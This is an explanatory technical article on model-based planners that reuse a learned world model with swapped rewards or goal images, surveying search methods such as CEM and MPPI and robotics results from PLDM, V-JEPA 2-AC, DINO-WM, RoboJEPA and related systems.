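# Reward swapping in model-based planners and the exploitation of world-model errors

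## What is a planner with a replaceable reward?

A model-based planner is a program that chooses its actions by simulating them first. It uses a world model (or dynamics model), which is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward, which is a number that rates each predicted step. The planner tries many action sequences in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and keeps the sequences with the highest totals. Engineers mostly build such systems for real and simulated robots, because trial and error in the real world is slow, expensive or dangerous.

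The reward specifies the system's goal and is separate from the world model, so an engineer can replace the reward without changing the model. This is called reward swapping. It is attractive because learning how the world responds to actions usually takes the most data and computation, and swapping the reward avoids repeating that work. However, the planner searches among the model's predictions, and some of those are wrong.

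### The planning objective

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definitions. A state s describes the situation at one moment, for example a robot's position and speed. An action a is something the robot can do in that state. The transition function is the true rule of the environment: for each state and action, it gives the probability of every possible next state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from s to s′ by way of a. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

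r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Writers on planning often speak of cost where others speak of reward. Cost is just reward with the sign flipped.

The planner has no access to the true transition function, so it uses a learned approximation, f. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple recipe. The robot acts under some starting policy and records the states, actions and next states. A learning algorithm then adjusts f until f(s, a) is as close as possible to the recorded next states, for instance by minimizing the squared error, and the planner uses the result. The squared error does not depend on the reward, so the reward can change later while f stays the same.

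Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, write the planning problem itself in one line. With a horizon of n steps, and starting from the current state s₀, it amounts to this:

choose a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ to maximize R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ), where sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ)

This sum omits the discount because it stops after n steps. f predicts every state after s₀, so the total is the plan's predicted return. The plan's true return is the total reward the robot receives when it carries out the plan. The two returns agree only to the extent that f predicts the states correctly.

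### How the search works

With continuous actions there are infinitely many possible plans, so planners sample from them, often with the cross-entropy method (CEM).

A robot starts in a room with a wall two metres to its east. A door in the wall, from one to three metres north of the robot's starting point, leads to a second room. The state is the robot's position, in metres east and north of where it started. A plan consists of two moves, each of at most three metres along either axis. The goal is to reach the second room, so the reward for each predicted position is minus its distance from the middle of that room, which is 4 metres east and 2 metres north of the start. Distance here means metres east or west plus metres north or south.

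CEM starts with a bell curve for every number in the plan, centred on not moving at all. It draws plans at random from these curves, runs each through the world model, and scores the predicted positions. Suppose it draws five:

| Plan | Predicted positions (east, north) | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 east and 2 north, then 2 east | (1, 2), (3, 2) | −3 − 1 = −4 |
| 1 north, then 3 east and 1 north | (0, 1), (3, 2) | −5 − 1 = −6 |
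| 3 east, then 1 east | (2, 0), (2, 0) | −4 − 4 = −8 |
| 2 north, then 1 west | (0, 2), (−1, 2) | −4 − 5 = −9 |
| 1 west, then 1 south | (−1, 0), (−1, −1) | −7 − 8 = −15 |

The model correctly predicts that the plan heading straight east gets stuck at the wall. CEM keeps the best few plans and discards the rest. If it keeps two, they are the plans that go through the door. CEM moves the centre of each bell curve to the average of these two plans, which makes the first move 0.5 metres east and 1.5 north, and the second 2.5 east and 0.5 north. It also resets the width of each curve to match how much the two plans differ. That completes one round. In the next round, most of the plans will already head for the door, and the search continues to refine them. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner chooses the average plan.

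Real planners do the same on a larger scale. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images. For each decision, PlaNet ran ten rounds of 1,000 candidate plans, each 12 steps long, and kept the best 100 from each round. This took roughly 120,000 world-model predictions per decision.

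Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples plans around a current best guess, but it averages all of them, weighting each by exp(−cost/λ), instead of discarding the worst. The temperature λ sets how steeply the weights fall as cost rises, and a low temperature lets the best plan dominate, as *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) explains. In the two-room example with λ = 2, the best plan gets about 63% of the weight, the other plan through the door gets 23%, and the plan that gets stuck at the wall still gets 9%.

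*An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control* (2019) derives both CEM and MPPI from a single framework. CEM averages the samples whose cost falls under a threshold and refits the spread. MPPI averages all the samples with exponential weights and leaves the spread unchanged. PlaNet's version of CEM starts afresh after every observation to avoid getting stuck near a mediocre plan. MPPI carries its average plan forward to the next decision and resets the spread to a preset value, according to *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026). So right after a reward swap, an MPPI planner begins its search from a plan it made for the old reward.

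Once the robot has a plan, it executes only the first action, observes the resulting state, discards the rest of the plan and plans again. This is called model predictive control, or MPC. Because every new plan starts from an observed state, the robot corrects for a slipping wheel or a small prediction error at the next step. Gammelli and colleagues trace the method to chemical plants in the 1970s, whose processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to keep up with. Robots now replan tens or hundreds of times a second.

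In the example, the robot moves half a metre east and one and a half north, finds that it is actually at, say, (0.4, 1.5), and searches again from there. Replanning also lets the goal change halfway through a task, since the next search can use the new reward.

### Swapping the reward

Now suppose a chaser is in the far room, four metres due east of the robot's starting point, and the model predicts that it will stand still for the next two steps. The robot's new goal is to stay away from the chaser, so the new reward for each predicted position is that position's distance from the chaser.

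Take the same five plans. Their predicted positions do not change, because the world model has not changed. Their scores do. The two plans through the door earn 8 each. Getting stuck at the wall earns only 4, since it leaves the robot two metres from the chaser. Going north and then west earns 13, and going west and then south earns 11, so these two survive, and the average plan now leads away from the door. (The formula measures distance straight through the wall. A more careful reward would count the detour through the door, and putting it in would again mean changing only the reward.)

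Written out as a program, with PlaNet's settings, the whole planner looks like this:

```
repeat 10 times:
    draw 1,000 plans from the current bell curves
    predict the states of each plan with the world model
    score each plan: add up REWARD over its predicted states
    refit the bell curves to the best 100 plans
execute the first action of the average plan, observe, start again
```

Only the scoring line uses the goal. The program in Sancaktar and colleagues' paper has this structure. Their simulated robot arm first plays with blocks under a curiosity reward. Several copies of the world model each predict the next state, and the reward rises as their predictions diverge, which sends the arm toward situations the models have not yet learned. Later the arm gets tasks such as stacking, and the model gets no further training. Both phases call the same planner with the same kind of model,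 and only the reward argument differs.

The reward can only score things the model predicts. If the robot's state held only its own position, the model would not predict the chaser's position, and the planner could not compute a reward based on distance from the chaser.

A trained policy has no such line to edit. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps a state directly to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts its weights until the actions earn a high return under one particular reward. A policy trained to reach the far room would turn toward the door because of the combined effect of thousands of weights, none of which represents "far room" by itself. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that a new task requires a new reward function and the policy must learn again from scratch, whereas a world model can be reused once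 someone redefines the goal. Some policies take a goal as an extra input, but they still have to learn during training how to act on goals.

### What can serve as a reward

The distance formulas above are the simplest kind of reward. Someone writes a function of the state, and the planner evaluates it on each prediction. This works when the state is made up of quantities with known meanings, such as the positions and speeds of blocks. The curiosity reward is also a formula, but it uses the disagreement among several models where a task reward would use the position of a block.

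Many current world models do not predict quantities like these. A latent world model predicts compressed features of an observation rather than the observation itself, and it is hard to write a reward formula over such features. A goal image can be used instead. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) trains on camera images and actions, without rewards. At planning time, the user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, the model's encoder turns it into features, and the planner scores each plan by how closely the features it would lead to match those of the picture. The user can then change the goal by changing the picture. This works well for "reach the far room" but much less well for "stay away from the chaser", because no single picture shows what success looks like.

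PlaNet has a learned reward predictor, a small neural network that estimates the reward from the latent state. It is trained on rewards recorded while the agent acted. A planner can use any such predictor, but switching to a new goal requires examples labeled with the new reward. The predictor can also make errors, in addition to any in the dynamics.

The last form is a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward from a state onward. A sum of rewards over n steps leaves out everything after step n. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that brakes too late because its planning horizon is too short. Planners therefore add the value of the last predicted state to the sum, as an estimate of the reward after step n.

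A value function is valid only for the reward it was trained on. Sancaktar and colleagues say that adding one sacrifices "the flexibility in exchanging R". In the two-room example, suppose that a value function trained when the goal was to reach the far room adds 10 points to any plan that ends beyond the door. If the engineer changes the reward to staying away from the chaser but leaves the old value function in place, the plans through the door go from 8 to 18 points and beat the best of the others, at 13. The robot walks into the room with the chaser, even though the planning code has no error and the new reward is exactly what the engineer wrote. To get the swap right, the engineer must either train a new value function, which loses much of the benefit of swapping rewards, or drop the old one and accept a planner that looks only n steps ahead.

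### Where the idea comes from

According to the survey by Moerland and colleagues, Atkeson and Santamaría (1997) first described reusing a learned model for a new reward, in the robotics conference paper *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The task was to swing up a pendulum. After 100 trials the experimenters changed the reward, and the model-based learner adapted much faster than the direct one, with less new data from the real environment. The problem later became its own field, multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies several reward functions under the same dynamics.

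In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, included the separation in a proposal for human-level AI. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, including a world model, an actor that proposes action sequences, and a cost module that computes a single number for the system's "discomfort". Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare the resulting cycle to MPC with a learned model.

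LeCun's design puts the goal in a separate cost module, which has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers things like damage to the system. The critic is trainable and predicts the future intrinsic cost, so it is effectively a value function. Another module, the configurator, switches tasks and may adjust the world model as well as the cost, so the design is not quite plain reward swapping, although people sometimes cite it that way. How to build and train the configurator was an open question in Meta AI's account.

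### Three senses of "goal-neutral"

Hafner and colleagues write that learned dynamics "can be independent of any specific task" and so may transfer to other tasks. Claims like this are common, and all amount to calling the world model goal-neutral, meaning that it favours no goal. They can mean three quite different things.

In the weakest sense, the interface sense, a world model is goal-neutral if a planner can use it with any reward that can be expressed in terms of the model's predictions. This depends only on how the software fits together, so anyone can check it by reading the code. The two-room planner's model and PlaNet's dynamics model both meet this definition.

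A model is goal-neutral in the training sense if no reward shaped the model or its data. PlaNet does not qualify, because its training objective includes predicting the reward and, apart from a few random episodes at the start, the agent gathered its data by planning for that same reward. The block-playing arm comes closer, as no task reward played any part in its training, but its curiosity reward determined which situations it saw. *Fast LeWorldModel* uses no reward labels, so its training objective is goal-neutral, but its data may not be, because recordings without reward labels may still come from someone who was pursuing a goal.

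In the accuracy sense, which is the most demanding, a model is goal-neutral if its predictions are equally reliable along the plans that different rewards call for. Suppose the two-room robot learned its model from a thousand trips through the door. The model may predict positions to the centimetre in the doorway but hardly at all in the south-west corner. An engineer can still plug in the chaser reward and get a plan, but the plan will run through the part of the room where the model is weakest. *AnyGoal* (2026) gives a measured example, in which a model trained on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, does poorly on Avoid-T, although Avoid-T needs only familiar movement in the plane.

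A model that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. A model with a neutral interface can be much more accurate in some situations than in others, and so can a model trained without any reward, if its data cover only a small part of the world. When someone swaps rewards, accuracy determines whether the new plan works. It is also the hardest of these properties to check, because it depends on states that the new reward will lead to and the old data may never have covered. Average prediction error is a poor measure of it. As Gammelli and colleagues warn, an optimizer tends to exploit a model's inaccuracies, so a few badly overrated plans can matter more than thousands of good predictions elsewhere.

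## Do planners succeed at rewards they were never trained on?

Planners often succeed at new rewards in small simulated environments, as long as the training data covered the situations that the new reward leads to. Coverage is hard to measure in most datasets, so the most useful experiments use data that the researchers generated themselves, knowing what it left out. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 23 such datasets from two navigation environments. The datasets contain states and actions but no rewards, and they differ in size, the length and quality of the trajectories, and the places those trajectories visit.

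One environment closely resembles the two-room example. A dot moves around a 64-by-64-pixel picture of two rooms joined by a single door. It can move at most 2.45 pixels per step and has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a goal in the other room.

PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model) is the only one of the six methods that plans. Like *Fast LeWorldModel*, it takes an image as its goal, and its predictor works on image features. Training pulls the predicted features toward those the encoder computes from the real next image. Extra loss terms keep the encoder from giving every image the same features, which would make prediction trivial. At test time, an MPPI planner minimizes the distance between the predicted features and the goal's features, summed over the plan.

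The other five methods learn policies, four of which take the goal as an extra input. GCBC imitates the recorded actions that led to a given state, CRL learns which states are reachable from which, GCIQL learns a value function over states and goals, and HIQL uses one policy to pick subgoals and another to reach them. The fifth, HILP, learns a feature space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction through that space.

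### Turning pursuit into escape

Sobal and colleagues tested their trained models on a new task with no further training. A chaser follows the shortest path to the dot, and the dot must stay at least 1.4 pixels away from it for 100 steps. An image can show failure at this task but not success, so the experimenters gave PLDM the chaser's current position as the goal and flipped the sign of the cost, which made the planner maximize the distance to that position rather than minimize it. The model does not predict the chaser's moves, so each plan is computed as if the chaser stood still, but the planner replans at every step using the chaser's new position.

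The experimenters left the four goal-conditioned policies out of the chaser test because those policies can only travel to a goal. They could include HILP because its policy accepts a direction, which they reversed. For comparison, they also ran a dot that never moves and one that moves at random. PLDM evaded the chaser better than HILP did and ended its episodes farther from it.

Changing one sign reversed the goal. This was an easy case for the world model because the training data for this test covered both rooms and the door, and escaping takes the same ordinary movements as reaching a goal. The flexibility also required more computing time. PLDM took about 13.4 seconds to run a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL.

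### A door missing from the data

In the good data, about 35% of the trajectories went through the door. Sobal and colleagues also generated a dataset of the same size, 3 million steps, in which every trajectory stayed in one room. The test still required the dot to reach the other room. These are the average success rates over three training runs:

| Method | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
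|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The reward is the same in both columns, so this tests coverage, on which a reward swap also depends.

PLDM's success rate fell from 79.6% on the good data to 34.4% on data with no trajectories through the door. It ranked last of the six methods on the good data but second without the door trajectories. HILP scored 100% on the same data, so a much higher score than PLDM's is possible. The trajectories cover both rooms but never cross between them, and Sobal and colleagues suspect that the structure of HILP's feature space makes it easy to join trajectories from the two sides. PLDM may fail because its predictor never learned what happens in the doorway or because distance in its feature space is a poor guide to the route, and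 the success rates are consistent with both explanations.

Other gaps in the training data hurt PLDM less. It could learn from trajectories of only 16 steps, although the longest routes take about 90, because its predictor needs only single steps, which the planner joins together. The goal-conditioned policies failed when trained on trajectories that short. In the second environment, a set of mazes, PLDM trained on as few as five layouts could navigate new ones, where the other methods failed. PLDM's data therefore need not contain the whole task or even the same map, but it helps a great deal if they contain every kind of step the task requires.

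### From standing to running

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) tested reward swaps in several directions using the walker, a simulated two-legged body with separate tasks for standing, walking and running. All three tasks share the same body and physics, and their rewards differ mainly in the forward speed they require. For each task, the experimenters recorded a policy at five stages of its training, so the data range from random movement to skilled performance. They trained a separate world model on each task's data, then used each model with a CEM planner on all three rewards. The highest possible score is 1,000.

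| Source of the model | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing data | 898 | 854 | 395 |
| Walking data | 931 | 869 | 504 |
| Running data | 865 | 840 | 465 |
| True simulator | 968 | 921 | 590 |

Most swaps lowered the score only slightly. The exception was the model trained on standing data, which scored 395 at running, 15% below the model trained on running data and about two-thirds of the same planner's score with the true simulator. Lutter and colleagues expected transfer from standing to running to be worse than the reverse, because a running walker passes through standing postures while a standing one never moves fast.

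Those figures come from deterministic models, which predict a single next state. Lutter and colleagues also trained stochastic models, which predict a bell curve over next states, and these transferred far worse. A stochastic model trained on standing data scored 141 on running. One trained on running data scored 328 on walking, compared with 750 for one trained on walking data. As with HILP and the missing door, whether the same data supports a new task can depend on the kind of model.

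The clearest example in their paper of a failure caused by gaps in the training data involves a pole hinged to a cart. With a model learned from random actions, the planner could swing the pole up but could not balance it, because the random actions had never brought the pole near the balancing position. For the same reason, they warn that a model trained on data from an agent pursuing one task is specialized, and that its reward then "cannot be interchanged at will".

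One remedy is to collect the data without any task. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested 24 exploration rewards, including several forms of curiosity, and kept task rewards from shaping the world model. They built on DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside its world model instead of searching for a plan at every step, so their experiments test reuse of the model, not online planning. On 25 control tasks, many of the exploration rewards led to policies that matched an agent trained on the task, before any practice at it. In Craftax, a survival game where the player must gather materials and craft tools in the right order, the best reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's performance. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may predict familiar states accurately but poorly represent the transitions needed for further progress.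 For example, an agent that never makes a stone pickaxe while exploring collects no data on what the pickaxe can do.

### Planning with skills and with blocks

Exploration can also aim for behaviour that is easy to predict. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, introduced a method called DADS, which learns a set of skills and a model of their effects at the same time. A skill z is an input to a policy that makes it behave in a particular way, such as walking in one direction. The model q(s′ | s, z) gives the probability of the next state s′ when the agent uses skill z in state s. During training, the policy earns this reward:

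log [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) over randomly drawn skills zᵢ ]

The reward is high when the outcome is predictable from the skill and unlike the outcomes of other skills. Afterwards, an MPPI planner searches over sequences of skills, whereas an ordinary planner would search over motor commands.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to reach goals it had never trained for, with minus the distance to the goal as the new reward. Their planner kept the ant closer to its goals than ordinary model-based planners did, including one whose model had trained on trips to the test goal. As goals moved farther away, up to 30 metres, the planner's performance declined gradually, while a goal-conditioned policy's performance dropped suddenly beyond the distances it had trained on.

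For these tests, however, the experimenters made navigation easier by giving the skill model only the ant's horizontal position, which favoured skills that spread out across the floor. DADS also discourages behaviour with unpredictable results. A simulated cheetah, for example, learned to run in both directions but not to flip over, because its landings were hard to predict. A planner with a reward for somersaults would therefore have no suitable skill to choose.

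Sancaktar and colleagues tested their block-playing robot arm on a wider variety of rewards. Its world model is a graph neural network, which represents each block as a node and learns how pairs of objects affect each other, so the same model works with more or fewer blocks. After about six and a half hours of simulated play with four blocks, the arm was tested on tasks with four blocks. It moved 97% of the blocks to their assigned places, turned 88% onto their sides and threw 61% onto targets beyond its reach. With an ordinary neural network instead of the graph network, the figures were 83%, 25% and 32%.

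Towers were much harder. The arm completed 91% of two-block towers, 27% of three-block towers and 2% of four-block towers. If it had placed the third block as reliably as the second, it would have completed about 83% of three-block towers.

These swaps also required finding rewards that the planner could follow, though the model stayed the same throughout. For throwing, a reward based only on distance could lead the arm to push blocks out of its reach without getting them to the target, so Sancaktar and colleagues added a bonus for landing there. For flipping, they added a small penalty for moving the gripper away from its starting position, which helped the arm turn blocks in place instead of flicking them from the side. They also adjusted the planner's settings for individual tasks, including how far ahead it looked.

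### Moving the target or changing the task

The tall towers may have failed because the model predicted them badly, or because the planner looked only 30 steps ahead. Running the same planner with the learned model and then with a perfect simulator can separate such causes. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) makes this comparison with a model that predicts named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, alongside its latent features. The reward is a formula over the named properties, so anyone can replace it directly. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and extends the promising branches.

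The model learned with a goal in one of four rooms, and the new reward moved the goal to the opposite room. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the new reward changed the boxes' target locations. Without further learning, the planner succeeded in an average of 75.6% of episodes, compared with 79.3% when it used the perfect simulator. On these tasks, the search therefore limited success more than the model did. However, each challenge had only nine episodes, and the planner never solved the hardest challenge in the largest 3D environment.

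Tamassia and colleagues also tried to adapt DreamerV3 to the new goals. They relabelled its recorded experience with the new rewards and trained a new policy inside its world model, but the new policy failed in four of the five environments. In two of those four, DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task either, so poor transfer does not explain all the failures.

Most tests in this literature change the target but keep the reward formula, so the ant, the dot in the maze and the Sokoban player get a new place to go or to put something. The chaser experiment reverses the formula, the walker is rewarded for a different speed, and the robot arm has to do several kinds of task with its blocks. In all these cases, swapping worked best when the planner could earn the new reward in states that the data covered. It worked less well when the planner had to run using data collected from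 standing, or craft tools that exploration had rarely produced. The models were also small, and each learned a single environment or family of environments, unlike large pretrained world models. Hardly any of the experiments used a new reward chosen to draw the planner away from its data. One exception is the 2020 work on the offline learning method MOPO, which relabelled old recordings with rewards for different behaviour.

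## Can large pretrained world models plan toward any goal?

Large pretrained world models can plan toward many goals they never trained on, if the user can supply a picture of the goal and the robot can reach it in a few steps. Most are trained in two stages. An encoder or video generator first learns from a large amount of video without recorded actions, and engineers then train a predictor on a much smaller set of trajectories with them. They hope the model will learn how objects generally look and move from the video, and so need the trajectories only to learn what the robot's commands do. At test time, a planner such as CEM searches for actions whose predicted outcome matches the goal.

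### V-JEPA 2-AC, step by step

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to a robot arm. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design in which a network predicts the features of a missing part of its input instead of the pixels. Its billion-parameter encoder learned this way from over a million hours of internet video. The trained model can predict how a scene might continue, but not how a given command to the arm would change it.

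The experimenters then froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor with 300 million parameters. They called this model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned", and trained it on under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. Seven numbers describe the gripper at each moment: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers between consecutive frames, which are a quarter of a second apart. As in PLDM, training pulls the predicted features of the next frame toward the real ones. Another loss term compares features after two predicted steps, so that the predictor also learns to work from its own output. Training used no rewards, task descriptions or success labels, and the recordings included failed attempts.

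The goal is a photograph of the desired outcome, as in *Fast LeWorldModel*. With z* for the photograph's features, the planner minimizes this cost:

C(a₁, …, aₙ) = ‖P(a₁, …, aₙ; s, z) − z*‖₁

Here s is the gripper's current state, z holds the features of the current camera image, and P gives the predicted features after n actions. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over about 360,000 features. For each decision, CEM ran ten rounds of 800 candidates, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. With these settings n was 1, so the planner looked one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 cm.

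Assran and colleagues tested the model on arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had trained on over a million robot trajectories and that they fine-tuned on Droid to accept goal images. Each figure averages 20 trials, ten per lab:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
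| Move while holding the cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding the box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place the cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place the box | 65% | 10% |

Reaching worked even though the model's cost was somewhat inaccurate. In one reaching task, the correct action was a 10 cm move, but the cost was lowest for a move of about 5 cm. With replanning, such an error adds little more than an extra step. Grasping requires more accuracy, because a gripper that misses the rim of the cup fails to grasp it.

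For pick-and-place, the experimenters supplied three photographs as goals: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner planned toward the first for four steps, the second for ten, and the third for four. People had therefore divided the task into stages, and the planner only had to get from each stage to the next.

### DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM

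Researchers have since used three related models to study how planners fail. One such failure is an adversarial plan, which the model predicts will reach the goal but which fails when executed.

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a frozen encoder from DINOv2, a network trained on still images. The encoder divides an image into small patches and computes features for each. For each environment, they trained a predictor on recorded trajectories without rewards. The predictor takes the patch features of recent frames and the actions, and outputs the patch features of the next frame. A CEM planner then searches for actions that minimize the squared distance between the final predicted features and those of a goal image.

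On 50 random start and goal pairs per environment, DINO-WM succeeded in 98% of trials in a maze, 96% in a two-room environment, 92% with a simulated arm and 90% on Push-T. DreamerV3's world model, trained on the same data without rewards, did slightly better in the maze and the two rooms but succeeded in only 30% of trials on Push-T. Much of DINO-WM's advantage comes from representing each image as patches. With one summary vector per image, its success on Push-T fell to 44%, probably because a summary loses the block's exact position.

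Replanning also helps. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DINO-WM using CEM with and without replanning. Replanning raised success from 78% to 92% on Push-T and from 74% to 82% in the two-room environment, while success in the maze stayed at 90%.

LeWorldModel (LeWM), on which *Fast LeWorldModel* builds, plans toward goal images in the same way as DINO-WM, but it is not a large pretrained model. Its encoder and predictor are trained together, as PLDM's are, on images and actions from a single environment.

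Terver and colleagues (2026) studied which design choices make this family of planners work. They varied the architecture, the training and the planner, and combined the best choices into one model, JEPA-WM. Its predictor for Droid has about 229 million parameters and was trained on 8,000 trajectories, according to *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026).

### What distance to a goal image measures

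All these planners treat a state as close to the goal in the world if its features are close to the goal's. Training does not ensure that this is true. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that even perfect prediction does not determine the distances between features.

Suppose an encoder E and a predictor h make no errors, so that h(E(s), a) is always exactly the encoding of the next state. Now take any invertible matrix M and define a new pair:

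E′(s) = M·E(s) and h′(z, a) = M·h(M⁻¹z, a)

The new predictor undoes M, makes the old prediction and applies M again, so it is also perfect, but distances in the new features are different. If two goals differ from the current state by (1, 0) and (0, 2) in the old features, the first goal is closer. If M stretches the first axis by four, the differences become (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the second goal is closer. A planner would rank the two goals in opposite orders under the two models, even though both models predict the future equally well.

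This shows only that distances can be misleading, but Sommer and Schilling also found that they were misleading in practice. They tested LeWM in TwoRoom, where two points on either side of a wall can look close even though the route between them is long. With CEM and feature distance, LeWM succeeded in 84.0% of trials on 25-step tasks and 13.3% on 100-step tasks. They then replaced the distance with a learned estimate of how many steps remain to the goal, and kept the world model and planner the same. Success rose to 100% on the short tasks and 73.0% on the long ones.

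This estimate takes the goal as an input, unlike the value functions in the first section, so it still works when the goal image changes. But it did not help every model. PLDM's success rate on the long tasks was 52.0% with feature distance and 49.3% with the learned estimate.

### Does a larger model reach more goals?

Zholus and colleagues trained RoboJEPA predictors ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, all on top of the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. Their data cover 12 kinds of robot and include 6,692 hours of recorded actions, over a hundred times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC had. They found that the prediction error L falls with training compute C along a smooth curve:

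L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to the models with up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the two larger models. The largest models' errors are already close to E, so further progress will probably need more varied data.

In a simulated kitchen, models gained new abilities one after another as training compute grew. They could move the gripper to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²², and pushing an object toward a target took about 10²². Pushing is hard because the arm has to finish where it started, so the goal image differs from the current one only in the object's position. The arm must first move away from its goal pose, which raises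 the cost, before it can lower the cost by pushing the object.

Zholus and colleagues conclude that average prediction error is a reliable substitute for robot tests. Their result compares models of different sizes on a fixed set of goals, with the error measured along recorded actions. It does not show what happens to one model when a new goal leads away from the recordings, so it need not conflict with the earlier point that a few overrated plans can ruin a planner with a low average error. The link between prediction error and robot performance was also weak at first in the obstacle task, where a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Larger models did better only after the experimenters trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

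The experimenters then gave a real arm a single image of the final state, without the intermediate photographs that V-JEPA 2-AC had been given. For comparison, they ran π₀.₅, a policy that takes text instructions and had been fine-tuned on Droid.

| Task | RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 30% | 67% | 5% |
| Lift and hold | 2% | 50% | 0% |
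| Pick and place | 17% | 27% | 53% |

Larger models were much better at grasping and lifting, but not much better at pick-and-place. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 31% on that task and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 21%, so the trend is unclear with only 30 trials per model.

The comparison with π₀.₅ is loose, since the two systems differ in training and in how they receive the goal, but it illustrates the appeal of a replaceable goal. Most of Droid consists of pick-and-place, the one task at which π₀.₅ did better. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π₀.₅ could not lift because instructions with the word "lift" are rare in the data. A planner that receives its goal as an image does not depend on how often a particular verb appears in the training data.

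### Planning with generated video

Some world models predict the future as video instead of features. Anything that can score an image can then score a plan, but generating the video is slow. Assran and colleagues tested this approach with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, which they fine-tuned on Droid. Planning a single action took four minutes. The Cosmos planner reached 80% of positions, grasped the box in 20% of trials, and failed every trial at grasping the cup or at pick-and-place. In the same lab, V-JEPA 2-AC scored 60% at grasping the cup and 50% to 80% at pick-and-place. V-JEPA 2-AC also searched ten times as many candidates, which may explain part of the gap.

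Navigation requires less fine detail. In *Navigation World Models*, Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter video model on recordings from robots and people moving around. Given a picture of a destination, the planner simulates possible routes and picks the one whose final frame looks most like the picture. It can also obey limits on the route, such as going forward before turning. In unfamiliar places, the model's predictions gradually come to resemble the training data.

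Realistic video is not enough for planning. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video world models, distinguishes smooth video from video that depicts a consistent world. For example, a video could look smooth from frame to frame even if a cup passes behind a box and comes out a different colour. The benchmark *World-in-World* (2025) tests the difference by putting video models inside agents that must recognize objects, navigate, answer questions or manipulate things. Better-looking video did not reliably make the agents more successful, and how accurately the video followed their actions mattered more. Extra training on recordings that include actions helped more than switching to a stronger video generator.

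### Training policies in imagination

Other systems, such as DreamerV3, train a policy inside the world model instead of searching for plans. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this with Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained its world model on about 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, and only a small part of these recordings needed to include the players' actions. They then added a reward predictor and trained a policy entirely inside the model. The resulting agent could find diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it succeeded in under 1% of attempts. For a new task, Dreamer 4 needs a reward predictor that covers the task and further training of its policy.

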